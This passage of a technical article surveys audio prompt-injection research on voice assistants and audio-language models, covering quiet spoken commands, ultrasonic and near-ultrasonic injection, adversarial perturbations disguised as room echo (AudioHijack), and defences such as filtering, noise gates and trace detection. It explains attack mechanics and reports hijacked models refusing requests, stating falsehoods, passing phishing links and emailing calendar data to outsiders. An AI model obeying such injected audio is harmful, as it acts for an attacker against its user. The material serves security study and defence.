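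The advantage shrinks quickly if the user is close. At 50 cm the command would reach her at 40 dB SPL, and if she were holding the phone to her ear, it would be about as loud to her as at the microphone. Indoors, reflections from the walls make the sound fade more slowly than the formula predicts. But when the distances favour the attacker, no volume threshold at the microphone will catch the command, because it arrives there as loud as the user's voice.

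### Tests with spoken commands

Models often obey stray speech that is loud enough. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with four types of attack, all of which added unwanted audio to recordings. In the type closest to prompt injection, a user typed a question about a spoken summary of a scientific paper, while the added audio contained a different question. Another type added everyday sounds, such as a flushing toilet, to a conversation whose location the model had to guess. A third inserted stereotyped remarks about men and women before a question about a speaker's abilities. In the fourth, the model had to grade a recording, and the added audio included an instruction to treat the voice in it as the benchmark for the top score.

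The table shows the share of attacks that failed, so low figures mean a vulnerable model. The last column covers audio quality grading, where 1 means the false benchmark did not change the scores and values near 0 mean poor recordings scored almost as high as good ones.

| Model | Spoken question failed | Same, with a protective system prompt | Added sound failed | Grading index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
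| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 3% | 5% | 26% | 0.33 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 98% | 32% | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 32% | 10% | 0.31 |
| SALMONN-7B | 48% | 75% | 64% | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94% | 96% | 19% | 0.81 |

GPT-4o-audio-preview thus went along with the spoken question in 97% of trials, but the inserted stereotypes hardly affected it. It scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means unchanged answers, while Qwen-omni-turbo scored 0.43. No model did well on every test. The results for added sounds are the hardest to interpret. The sound of a flushing toilet is fair evidence that a conversation took place in a bathroom, so a model that gives that answer has arguably responded correctly to the doctored recording.

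Replacing synthetic voices with natural recordings changed the spoken-question results by no more than 2 points. When Hou and colleagues trained SALMONN further to follow instructions, it became more vulnerable, and the share of spoken questions that failed as attacks dropped from 48% to 27%.

They also varied the volume of the added audio. Louder additions had more effect on the grading of audio quality in nearly all models, but volume made little difference to GPT-4o and Qwen-omni-turbo on the stereotype test. When the models graded emotions, Qwen2-Audio's results were much more erratic below −14 dBFS than above it. That is the only level they discuss by number. It is several decibels louder than typical speech recordings and 46 dB louder than the hidden command in the example above.

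### Commands that overlap the user's voice

Because Hou's users typed their questions, the spoken command had no live voice to compete with. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, made the test harder by adding commands on top of a user's spoken request. They tested 11 models in a sandbox with simulated tools, with another language model helping to judge whether each had followed the user or the attacker. The commands began with words that imitated a system notice or a change of task. Four of the ten methods used recognisable kinds of speech:

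| How the command was spoken | Command followed, average | Lowest and highest model | User's request completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a foreign language | 72% | 46% to 93% | 17% |
| In a dialect | 56% | 25% to 72% | 28% |
| At altered speed | 42% | 10% to 79% | 27% |
| In a whisper | 6% | 1% to 16% | 23% |

Without an attack, the models completed the user's request 76% of the time. They obeyed the whispered command in only about one trial in 17, but it prevented them from completing the user's request in most of the others.

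The low figure for whispering is not evidence that quiet commands fail. Liu and colleagues boosted their injected audio and compressed its dynamic range so that it would survive overlapping with the user's speech, and they do not state how loud it was compared with the user. Whispering also changes the sound itself, since the vocal folds don't vibrate. Several current recognisers transcribe whispers well when nobody else is talking, so the low figure may be due mostly to the overlap, or to the software that turned synthetic speech into a whisper.

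Across 22,000 trials covering all ten methods, attacks worked as well or better when they overlapped more of the user's speech. The overlap mainly harmed the user's own request, which the models often completed less than 20% of the time when the attack covered more than three-quarters of it. A hidden source about 5 cm from the microphone could match the volume of the user's voice, so the attack wouldn't need to be timed to a pause.

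The defence proposed in the same study separates the mixture into two voices and checks whether they belong to different people. It ignores the second voice if its strength relative to the user's is below a set threshold. This avoids checking faint noise, but a sufficiently quiet command would also go unchecked.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, lowered the volume of harmful speech and joined it to harmless speech with a short overlap, usually half a second. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro questions such as whether the recording was suitable for a young child. The model failed to object in 47% of cases at both −6 dB and −8 dB, and in 51% at −10 dB. Each figure comes from 100 recordings, so the small rise could be chance.

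Even a clear rise would not have meant that quiet speech makes a better command, because a model that missed the harmful words entirely would also call the recording suitable. Total silence would therefore score 100% on this measure, whereas obedience should fall to zero as the command disappears. Yang and colleagues also deliberately kept all their speech audible to people, since they were studying how models judge content, not how to hide it.

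None of these studies found the level at which a current audio-language model stops obeying a spoken command, and a published figure is hard to find. Measuring it would mean lowering a command's volume in small steps, with the command alone in a file, in a pause in speech and under speech, while listeners at a fixed playback volume reported when they stopped noticing it. An attacker could use any range of levels in which the model still obeyed and listeners did not notice the command. The arithmetic suggests that this range is wide for a command alone in a file and narrow or absent for ordinary words under a louder voice.

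### Would a noise gate help?

A noise gate silences a recording whenever its level is below a threshold. A gate at −50 dBFS would remove the −60 dBFS command from the silent file and from the pause if it ran before any gain was applied. After normalisation, the command in the silent file is at −20 dBFS, so the gate would let it through.

The gate doesn't remove a command played under a louder voice, because the voice holds the gate open. An attacker who knows the threshold can also raise the command to −48 dBFS, though the gate has then at least forced them to make it 12 dB louder. At a volume setting that plays a full-scale sound at 80 dB SPL, the command would play at 32 dB SPL, and a user in a quiet room would have some chance of noticing it.

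An attacker could get around the gate by adding infrasound to the silent file, such as a 10 Hz tone at −40 dBFS. On equipment that could reproduce it, the same volume setting would play the tone at 40 dB SPL, more than 50 dB below the average hearing threshold at that frequency. A simple level meter doesn't distinguish audible from inaudible sound, so it would read about −40 dBFS and keep the gate open for the −60 dBFS voice. The system should apply its high-pass filter before it measures the level. Filtering first also prevents a related fault in normalisation, where a strong inaudible tone raises the measured level and the software turns the user's voice down.

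The main objection to gates is that they also remove quiet users' speech. *Leveraging Self-Supervised Models for Automatic Whispered Speech Recognition* (2024) describes whispered speech as lower in energy and amplitude than normal speech. Suppose a user's normal voice is recorded at −20 dBFS from half a metre away, and her whisper is 20 dB quieter. If she whispers from 4 m away, the extra distance lowers the level by up to another 18 dB, to about −58 dBFS. No threshold could reliably reject the attacker's command at −60 dBFS and accept hers. People with weak voices, which are common in Parkinson's disease, would face the same problem at closer range.

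Software that discards supposed silence already causes errors of this kind. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) put a speech detector in front of Whisper to remove any audio it classified as silence, and the error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Those whispers came from one speaker reading 16 messages. In a wider comparison of commercial and self-hosted systems on 107 speakers, four systems lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others lost less than 2%. Most of the systems could evidently recognise whispers when the audio reached the model.

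A speech detector is a poor substitute for a noise gate because it looks for the characteristics of speech as well as, or instead of, a certain volume. It might discard a user's whisper, which lacks the vibration of the vocal folds, and keep an attacker's command that has this vibration but is quiet. Mansoor and colleagues cut the share of whispered words lost by one system, Qwen3-ASR, from 32% to 6% by relaxing its detector, but a relaxed detector would presumably also admit more quiet commands.

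The product could avoid deleting anyone's speech by playing the user the same normalised audio that the model receives. She would then hear the command from the silent file at −20 dBFS, as loud as conversation, and could hardly miss it. If she wanted a summary of a long recording so that she wouldn't have to listen to it, the product could play only the stretches that the software had raised by more than, say, 20 dB. Live conversation is harder, since the assistant would have to wait for her to check. Playback also doesn't expose a command 40 dB below someone else's voice, because normalisation leaves the gap between them unchanged.

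## How does ultrasound reach a model as speech, and can software filter it out?

Strong ultrasound played near a microphone can reach the software as ordinary speech, whereas infrasound and quiet speech keep their original frequencies. The microphone creates this speech signal before any software receives the recording, so a digital low-pass filter can't prevent it. The filter can still remove ultrasound from an uploaded file.

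### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

To send speech by ultrasound, an attacker varies the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, in step with the speech. This is amplitude modulation, which AM radio also uses. For a simple example, replace the speech with a 1 kHz tone and take a carrier at 25 kHz. With *t* as the time in seconds, the signal at the microphone is

*s* = (1 + *m*) × cos(2π × 25,000*t*), where *m* = cos(2π × 1,000*t*).

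This is mathematically the same as three steady tones at 24, 25 and 26 kHz, all of them inaudible.

A perfectly linear microphone would output those three frequencies and no others, but real microphones and their amplifiers distort strong ultrasound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, who are a different team from the one behind the Lockout study, describe the output with an added squared term:

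output = *A* × *s* + *B* × *s*².

*B* is small compared with *A*. Since cos²*x* equals ½ + ½ cos 2*x*, the square is

*s*² = ½(1 + *m*)² + ½(1 + *m*)² × cos(2π × 50,000*t*).

The part with the cosine lies around 50 kHz. The other part no longer contains the carrier and expands to ½ + *m* + ½*m*². The *m* term is the 1 kHz tone, now at its own audible frequency. If the attacker had used speech instead of a tone, *m* would be the speech.

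| Frequency | Amplitude in the microphone's output | What the analogue low-pass filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Hz | 0.75*B* | Passes it, but a constant offset is not a sound |
| 1 kHz | *B* | Passes it: this is the copy |
| 2 kHz | 0.25*B* | Passes it as distortion |
| 24, 25 and 26 kHz | 0.5*A*, *A* and 0.5*A* | Removes most of it |
| 48 to 52 kHz | 0.75*B* at most | Removes nearly all of it |

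Zhang's team tested this with a 2 kHz signal on a 20 kHz carrier. The 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both microphones they tried, a chip of the kind used in phones and an electret from a headset. They then sent the word "Hey" by ultrasound to a phone and measured how much its spectrum differed from the original. The distortion score was 7.6, compared with 3.1 for ordinary playback. Speech recognisers usually still work at scores below 8.

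The squaring also explains why these attacks need powerful ultrasound. Halving the ultrasound's pressure at the microphone (a 6 dB drop) cuts the copy to a quarter (a 12 dB drop). In open air, this happens each time the distance from the source doubles, and air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech.

### Why a digital filter comes too late

In the example, the microphone makes the 1 kHz copy, the analogue filter then removes the ultrasound, and the converter samples what is left. The file contains a 1 kHz tone and no ultrasound. A digital low-pass filter could remove the tone only if its cut-off were below 1 kHz, which would also remove much of the user's speech. Resampling to 16,000 samples a second keeps everything up to 8 kHz, including the copy, and normalisation treats the copy like any other speech.

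If the carrier is near 20 kHz, some of the original signal may pass through the analogue filter into a recording made at 48,000 samples a second. Software can remove that remnant, but doing so leaves the copy at speech frequencies and deletes a clear sign of the attack.

An uploaded file reaches the model without passing through a microphone. Resampling removes any ultrasound in the file if the software first applies a low-pass filter just under 8 kHz.

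A careless program skips the filter. To get from 48,000 samples a second to 16,000, it simply keeps every third sample. Frequencies above 8 kHz then reappear at false, lower ones, an effect called aliasing. The false frequency is

|*f* − *n* × 16 kHz|,

where *f* is the original frequency and *n* is whichever whole number gives the smallest result. A 20 kHz tone lands at |20 − 16| = 4 kHz, within the speech band. Everything between 16 and 24 kHz moves down by 16 kHz and keeps its order, so speech hidden there would come out intelligible. It would be cleaner than a microphone's copy, because there is no squared term, and it would not need to be strong.

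Standard resampling libraries include the filter, so the fault comes mostly from hand-written code that skips it. Developers can check for it by sending a 20 kHz tone through the whole input path and looking for a 4 kHz tone in the output. Even with correct resampling, a file that is harmless as an upload could be a threat if someone plays it near a voice assistant, because the ultrasound then passes through a microphone.

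### From laboratory equipment to ordinary loudspeakers

The early experiments used commercial devices, most of which are now obsolete. *DolphinAttack* covered 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. The commands made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi. Their range depended heavily on the microphone hardware. A control command worked from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s and 165 cm on an Amazon Echo, but only 4 cm on an iPhone 6s. Even two iPhone SEs with the same specification differed, at 30 and 21 cm. On an Apple Watch, the command for airplane mode worked every time in office noise, but only 30% of the time in street noise.

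Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported attacks that worked on an Android phone from 3 m away and on an Echo from 2 m away, with an 80% success rate on the Echo.

Attackers can't extend the range just by adding power, because loudspeakers distort strong ultrasound too, which makes the command audible. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (a different paper with the same main title), split the signal among 61 small ultrasonic speakers. Each speaker carried only a narrow band of the speech frequencies, so its distortion produced no recognisable words, and the speakers' combined leakage was too quiet to hear. The attack reached 25 feet (7.6 m) but failed when the doors and windows were closed. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) cites a later system that reached 19.8 m using 40 speakers, a signal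 generator and a separate power supply.

SurfingAttack, which Yan, Liu and colleagues published in 2020, sent the ultrasound through a solid material instead of the air, so the attacker didn't need a line of sight to the device. *GhostTalk* (2022), a study of attacks through charging cables, states that SurfingAttack and earlier ultrasonic attacks required prior knowledge of the authorised user's voice and succeeded less often in noise.

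SurfingAttack still needed a special transducer. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) used the victim's own loudspeakers, which could play the signal from an app, a website or a video. Ordinary audio equipment often stops at about 22 kHz, and they counted everything above 16 kHz as inaudible, which left a band only 6 kHz wide. Standard amplitude modulation would have needed 12 kHz because it puts one version of the speech above the carrier and a mirror image below it, so they sent only one of the two. The microphone still recovers the speech because squaring the signal produces the difference between the carrier and each of the other frequencies.

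The NUIT attack targeted Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana at distances of up to 4.6 m. Xia and colleagues also examined the assistant's spoken reply, which could alert the user. Siri's replies had their own volume control, so an attacker could silence them and still play the attack through the same device. On the other three assistants, one volume setting controlled both the replies and the attack.

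An ultrasonic command is also harder to recognise when the user is already speaking. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, sent ten commands to four phones half a metre away and had a commercial recogniser transcribe the recordings. It got about 11% of the characters wrong when the command was alone, but 96% when someone else's speech overlapped it. Their attack, VRIFLE, therefore used an adversarial perturbation instead of spoken words and worked at up to 10 m. One perturbation disrupted recognition by silencing up to 27,531 user utterances that it had not been designed for, and another steered 18,956 utterances to what the attacker wanted.

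VRIFLE needs white-box access to the recogniser and a similar recording device to study the distortion, so it is harder to use against a commercial service than a spoken command is. Overlapping speech may also be less of a problem for attackers who target audio-language models, since many models in the *Piggybacking on Perception* study followed an audible command spoken over the user.

### Sirens' Whisper: whole prompts by near-ultrasound

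Most earlier attacks delivered only a few words, but a prompt for a language model can run to several sentences. Distortion that leaves a short command like "turn on airplane mode" recognisable could make a longer prompt unintelligible. In Sirens' Whisper, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Ling and colleagues measured how loudspeakers, rooms and microphones distort near-ultrasound, and adjusted their signal in advance to compensate.

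Ling and colleagues played the signal between 17 and 22 kHz through a consumer loudspeaker and recorded it with an iPhone 14 Pro, a Redmi Note 12 phone and a Hikvision microphone. In background noise of 50 to 60 dB, word error rates were only 2% to 4%. The hidden prompts led commercial and open models to comply with many harmful requests.

Success barely changed between 1 m and 4 m. The share of prompts that Grok-4, a commercial model, did not refuse fell from 78% to 70% when the loudspeaker was at a right angle to the microphone, and to 68% when the Redmi phone made the recording. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so these drops of four and five prompts could be due to chance.

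The three commercial text models, Grok-4, DeepSeek and GLM-4-Air, received transcripts from Alibaba's speech recogniser rather than the sound itself. The hidden prompt was visible in the transcript. These tests are good evidence that long prompts can survive transmission and transcription, but they provide little evidence about the companies' own voice products. Two audio-language models, GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, processed the sound directly and also often complied.

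All the tests were jailbreaks in which the hidden prompt was the only request. Ling and colleagues did not test whether a hidden prompt could override a live user's request or make an agent send an email.

Their listening test used 32 people aged 21 to 63. Each person heard one recording with the hidden signal and one without it, then had to say which of the two a third recording matched. Across five backgrounds, from quiet to street noise, listeners were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

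The published probabilities are consistent with six trials per person for each background, or 192 in total. With that many trials, true accuracy in the quiet setting could still have been as high as 59%, which is what listeners would score if they heard the signal in nearly one trial in five and guessed the rest of the time. The group also included no teenagers, who hear best in this band. Zhang's team had avoided carriers between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them.

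The reported sound level is hard to reconcile with the squared term. Ling and colleagues give about 70 dB SPL at 1 m, and the attack worked at both 1 m and 4 m. In the *DolphinAttack* tests, an Apple Watch needed about 106 dB to recognise every command, and a Galaxy S6 Edge needed 114 dB. Ultrasound 36 dB weaker than the Apple Watch needed should produce a copy 72 dB weaker, and moving from 1 m to 4 m should weaken the copy by another 24 dB.

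Newer microphones may distort near-ultrasound more, or the sound meter may have read too low at frequencies it was not built for. The loudspeaker might also have leaked faint audible speech, but the listeners would probably have noticed leakage loud enough for a recogniser to transcribe over 60 dB of noise. Measuring the ultrasound and the copy separately at the microphone would settle the question.

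### Microphones that resist ultrasound

Because the microphone creates the copy, changing the microphone can prevent it. Zhang's team recommended designs that suppress ultrasound, such as the iPhone 6 Plus, which recognised none of their ultrasonic control commands and responded to the wake phrase only from 2 cm away. NUIT also failed on this phone. Xia and colleagues attributed the phone's resistance to its low-gain amplifier, which produces little of the squared term. They don't recommend copying this design, because weak amplification also makes the phone worse at picking up the user's voice.

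A microphone could instead block ultrasound before it reaches the diaphragm. An electrical filter between the diaphragm and the amplifier would only partly work, because it could not undo any distortion from the diaphragm.

Another approach is to measure the ultrasound before the analogue filter removes it. Roy and colleagues point out that an extra ultrasonic microphone would be enough to detect an attack. *DolphinAttack* proposes a circuit that recovers the speech from the ultrasonic carrier and subtracts it from the microphone's output. Ordinary speech would pass through unchanged because it has no matching ultrasound. Both require new hardware, so they would not protect devices already in use.

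On existing devices, software can look for near-ultrasound that survived into the recording and check whether it matches the speech at lower frequencies. Xia and colleagues tested a detector based on surviving near-ultrasound only in simulation, because they had no access to the assistants' software, and reported no missed attacks and no false alarms. When Ling and colleagues recorded their own attack signals on three devices, only the Redmi phone preserved the near-ultrasound. The iPhone and the Hikvision microphone filtered it out but kept the lower-frequency copy of the speech, so this kind of detector would have had no near-ultrasound to compare with that copy.

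### The trace that squaring leaves

A detector can also look for evidence of the attack in the copy itself. The earlier expansion contained ½*m*² as well as *m*, so a microphone that reproduces the attacker's speech also adds the square of that speech. Most of the squared speech overlaps the voice and is hard to separate from it, but some falls below about 50 Hz, where human voices have almost no energy.

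If speech has components at 1,000 and 1,010 Hz, squaring their sum produces several new frequencies, including their difference, 10 Hz. Speech contains many such pairs, and together their differences form a slow signal that follows the loudness of the words. When a person speaks normally, the sound below 50 Hz is mostly background noise and does not follow the loudness of the words.

Roy and colleagues built a detector, LipRead, that checks for this relationship, and tested it on recordings from Samsung S6 phones and separate microphone chips. LipRead caught 98% of the attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. This is much stronger evidence than an earlier test in *DolphinAttack*, where a classifier correctly sorted seven attack recordings and seven normal ones. A detector that missed a third of all attacks would still catch all seven about 6% of the time.

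An adaptive attacker could try to hide the trace under low-frequency noise. Roy and colleagues argue that this would fail because the extra energy below 50 Hz would look suspicious. They also argue that other distortions strong enough to hide the trace would damage the command. Xia and colleagues disagree, saying that a carefully designed signal, such as theirs, can evade the existing software defences, including Roy's.

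The algebra shows that sending only one version of the speech beside the carrier, as NUIT does, still leaves a low-frequency trace. An attacker can shrink the trace by making the speech weaker relative to the carrier, since halving *m* halves the copy but reduces the trace, which depends on *m*², to a quarter. The weaker copy also shortens the attack's range. Ling and colleagues' compensation might also reduce the trace, since it is meant to make the copy more faithful, but they did not test their signal against LipRead.

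The high-pass filter that removes infrasound would also erase this evidence, so the trace detector has to run before the filter. The device's manufacturer can arrange this most easily. By the time audio reaches an app or cloud service, the phone's voice processing may have removed the lowest frequencies, and the microphone's filter may have removed the near-ultrasound. The attacker's words would remain in the same band as the user's. The developer would then need other safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm an action.

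## Can an instruction be hidden inside sound the listener does hear?

An attacker who can edit a recording can make an audio-language model give a chosen response by slightly changing the speech, music or noise the user expects to hear, without adding a voice. Several teams have demonstrated this with digital files, using models whose internal parameters they could inspect. There is less evidence that people fail to notice the changes, and even less that such attacks work through a loudspeaker.

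### Searching for a small change

The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation to the host recording, and has to find one that is both effective and small. Chen and colleagues, who hijacked the voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft, write this as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes

*L*(*M*(*x* + *δ*, *c*), *r*)

as small as possible while keeping ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*.

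- *x* is the host recording, as a list of samples.
- *δ* is the perturbation, a list of the same length with the amount to add to each sample.
- *M* is the model, and *c* is everything else it receives, mainly the user's request.
- *r* is the response the attacker wants.
- *L*, the loss, is a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to give that response.
- ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, for example its largest single value, and *ε* is the limit the attacker sets on it.

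The usual loss follows from how a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a response of *n* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*],

where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token of the response, given the audio, the request and the tokens before it. The attacker needs all these probabilities to be high, because they multiply. At 90% per token, a model would produce a 20-token response in full only 12% of the time, but at 99% it would do so 82% of the time.

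A 15-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 240,000 values to adjust, far too many for random guessing. An attacker with white-box access can instead calculate, for every sample at once, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss. The attacker then makes those small changes, recalculates and repeats.

Tiny adjustments to the samples are enough because their effects add up. Suppose that changing one sample by a thousandth of full scale raised the natural logarithm of the response's probability by 0.00001. If every sample contributed as much, changing all 240,000 would raise the logarithm by 2.4 and make the response 11 times as likely.

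The altered sound need not contain the instruction as words. The loss depends only on the model's response, so the search finds a pattern that makes that response likely, and the pattern may mean nothing to a person or a different speech recogniser. If a separate recogniser transcribed the altered recording, the transcript would probably contain only the original speech.

### From faint noise to masked noise

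*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an attack that adds a quiet perturbation to a recording so that Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribes it as a phrase the attacker chose. The attack was tested on 100 speech recordings with 10 false transcripts each, and all 1,000 attempts succeeded. On average, the perturbation peaked 31 dB below the speech, at about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Getting a chosen sentence from classical music took a stronger perturbation, 20 dB below the music. Removing speech from the transcript was easier, with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

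Garbling a transcript was also easier than producing a chosen one, which required many small adjustments instead of a single large one. The altered recordings stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them over the air.

Noise 31 dB below a voice can still be audible, especially in pauses, so later researchers placed the perturbation where the host audio would mask it, a method called psychoacoustic hiding. Schönherr and colleagues used it in 2018 against Kaldi, a recogniser that combines neural networks with older techniques. Qin, Carlini and colleagues used it in 2019 against Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

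For each short stretch of the host, software estimates a masking threshold *θ*(*k*), the level below which the host makes other sounds at frequency *k* inaudible. The attacker then adds a penalty to the loss, which is the average over all frequencies of

max(*p*(*k*) − *θ*(*k*), 0),

where *p*(*k*) is the level of the perturbation at that frequency. The penalty is zero wherever the perturbation lies under the threshold, and it grows with every decibel above. This allows a fairly strong perturbation next to a loud vowel but almost none in a silence.

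Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 recordings, and the recogniser transcribed every one exactly as they wanted. It got only 59% of sentences completely right on the clean versions.

They also tested whether people noticed, using 80 volunteers recruited online who wore headphones and could replay each recording. The table compares three kinds of perturbation. The researchers designed the one in the last column to also survive room echoes.

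| Listeners' answers | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked | Masked and built to survive echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 66% | 23% | 83% |
| Picked out the clean recording from a pair (guessing: 50%) | 82% | 66% | 89% |
| Judged the altered and clean recordings identical | 24% | 76% | 29% |

For comparison, 19% of listeners heard noise in clean recordings in the first study, and 6% did in the later study, which produced the last column. When both recordings in a pair were the same file, 85% of listeners called them identical. People who heard one recording on its own therefore hardly noticed the masked perturbation, but those who compared it directly with the original often did. A user who receives a tampered meeting recording normally has no original to compare it with.

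The last column shows the trade-off in making the attack more robust. In simulated rooms, the ordinary masked perturbation never worked. The more robust version worked about half the time, but most listeners heard noise in it. Qin and colleagues did not get it to work fully in a real room.

These attacks all targeted transcripts. Chen and colleagues found only one earlier study, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023, of a third party injecting instructions into multimodal language models through sound. It used perturbations to make two models write an attacker's instruction into their output, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. The study consisted of a few proof-of-concept cases and put no limit on the perturbations, so people could hear them.

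### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues call their method AudioHijack. They considered mixing a spoken command into the host audio, but a user could hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. They also considered matching the model's internal representation of the sound to that of a written instruction, but this tends to be unreliable because models represent sound and text differently.

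AudioHijack instead makes the model begin its response with text the attacker chose. The model treats the tokens it has already written as part of its input, so it tends to continue as if it had accepted the instruction. If the text is a correctly formatted request to use a tool, the software around the model may carry it out.

Because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, Chen and colleagues averaged the loss over many sample requests, both typed and spoken, so that the search favoured changes that worked for all of them. They also rewarded changes that raised the model's attention to the recording, meaning the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, recordings prepared for a single request produced the intended behaviour for 18% to 65% of other requests, depending on the behaviour and on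 whether the search included the attention reward. Recordings prepared for many requests did so for more than 77%.

Models that convert sound into discrete tokens posed another problem. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the token unchanged, until at some point the model abruptly switches to a different one, so the attacker has no useful gradient to guide the search. AudioHijack replaces this abrupt switch with a gradual approximation during the search.

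The tests covered 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the recording was empty or that the model could not process audio
- refusing the user's request
- stating false information, such as that scientists had proved the Earth flat
- passing on a phishing link
- taking on a persona, such as a pirate
- using tools without the user's permission

Each altered recording was tested with 100 user requests that had not been used to prepare it. For the first five kinds of misbehaviour, the average success rate across models was 84% to 94%, as judged by three language models. In tests of tool use on three models, the average was 79% to 96%. This counts as steering because the same method produced refusals, false statements and tool calls as the attacker chose, usually in the exact words the attacker had specified.

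The five behaviours without tools account for 13,000 trials. But Chen and colleagues chose one host recording for each of the 10 target responses, so with 13 models the trials appear to involve only 130 altered recordings. The trials are strong evidence that the attack works across different requests, but weaker evidence that it works with any recording an attacker might pick.

SpeechGPT was the exception, with the intended behaviour occurring in only 15% to 42% of its trials. The model has 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,000 in two other models that use discrete tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that this left their search too few options. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the false information and then corrected it in later responses.

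Among the tool-use tasks, the attack had its lowest average success rate on a two-step task, in which the model had to list the user's calendar events and then email them to an outside address. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often requested confirmation from the user before sending the email.

The altered part can also be a small fraction of a longer recording. Chen and colleagues changed 15 seconds of audio in clips from corporate earnings calls and tried to make the smallest model, Gemma-3n, respond that it could not process the audio. The attack worked in 97% of trials with a one-minute clip and 58% with a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. They did not test longer clips, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on an hour-long meeting.

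### Transfer to commercial agents

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings prepared on open models to three commercial agents. The table shows how often each agent behaved as the attacker intended.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
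| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two agents run on models with close open counterparts, which Chen and colleagues used to prepare the recordings. Voxtral-Small is a harder test because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different language model with about eight times as many parameters. Its average across the six behaviours was 45%, compared with 72% to 75% for the other two. The phishing link transferred worst, possibly because every character has to be correct.

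These percentages are higher than an attacker starting from nothing could expect, because the researchers sent only examples that had already succeeded on a local model. Attacks on Voxtral-Mini's tools succeeded locally about 86% of the time on average. If the attacks that failed locally had also failed on the commercial agent, its 65% success rate for tool misuse would fall to about 56%.

The agents were commercial models accessed through programming interfaces, with tools the researchers defined themselves. The researchers did not attack a finished assistant on a phone or smart speaker, where the maker might limit what the model can do. They also acknowledge that the attack does not transfer well between different families of models. This method would therefore be of little use against a company that keeps its weights private and has released no close relative of its model.

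### Why a change can pass for room echo

The perturbation in AudioHijack takes the form of an echo. In an ordinary room, a listener hears a voice directly and then hears many weaker copies as the sound bounces off walls and furniture. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response, the pattern of echoes that would follow a single sharp click. Applying this pattern to a dry recording, an operation called convolution, makes it sound as if someone had recorded it in that room. For a recording *x* and an impulse response *h*, the result at time *t* is

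*y*(*t*) = *h*(0)*x*(*t*) + *h*(1)*x*(*t* − 1) + *h*(2)*x*(*t* − 2) + …,

a sum of delayed copies of the recording at different strengths. AudioHijack starts from the impulse response of a real room and searches for slightly altered versions of it, which vary over the course of the recording.

This helps hide the change because an echo consists of the host's own sound. It is strong when the host is loud, fades when the host stops, and uses frequencies the host already contains, so the host masks much of it. Added noise can fill pauses and frequencies where nothing masks it. People are also used to hearing speech in rooms, so an echo they notice may not seem suspicious. Chen and colleagues got their best SNR with music, which often already contains much reverberation.

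### Is it imperceptible?

The main evidence for "imperceptible" in the study's title is computed measurements. The signal-to-noise ratio was 29.3 dB for speech, 28.6 dB for everyday sounds and 30.1 dB for music, so the change to the recording had roughly a thousandth of the recording's power. With the better of two methods that add noise, the ratios were lower, at 22.2, 25.3 and 27.2 dB.

However, an SNR depends on which recording the researchers treat as the original. For the echo method, Chen and colleagues compared the attack recording with a version of the host that already had ordinary room echo. This made the comparison fair, since the aim was to imitate natural reverberation, but the SNR therefore excludes the difference between the attacker's starting recording and the version with room echo.

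That difference can be much larger than the perturbation. If the echoes carry a tenth of the power of the direct sound, a recording with ordinary echo and no attack has an SNR of only about 10 dB against the dry original. The published 29 dB therefore measures how closely the attack resembles harmless reverberation. Someone who knew the original podcast or song could notice the added echo, but someone hearing an unfamiliar meeting would have no reason to.

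Another measurement in the study suggests that even the smaller difference may be audible. The echo attack scored 3.16 on PESQ, a formula that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech. Speech identical to the reference scores about 4.5. The attack's score was better than that of added noise, which reached 2.23 at best, but it still predicts some loss of quality compared with the reverberated reference.

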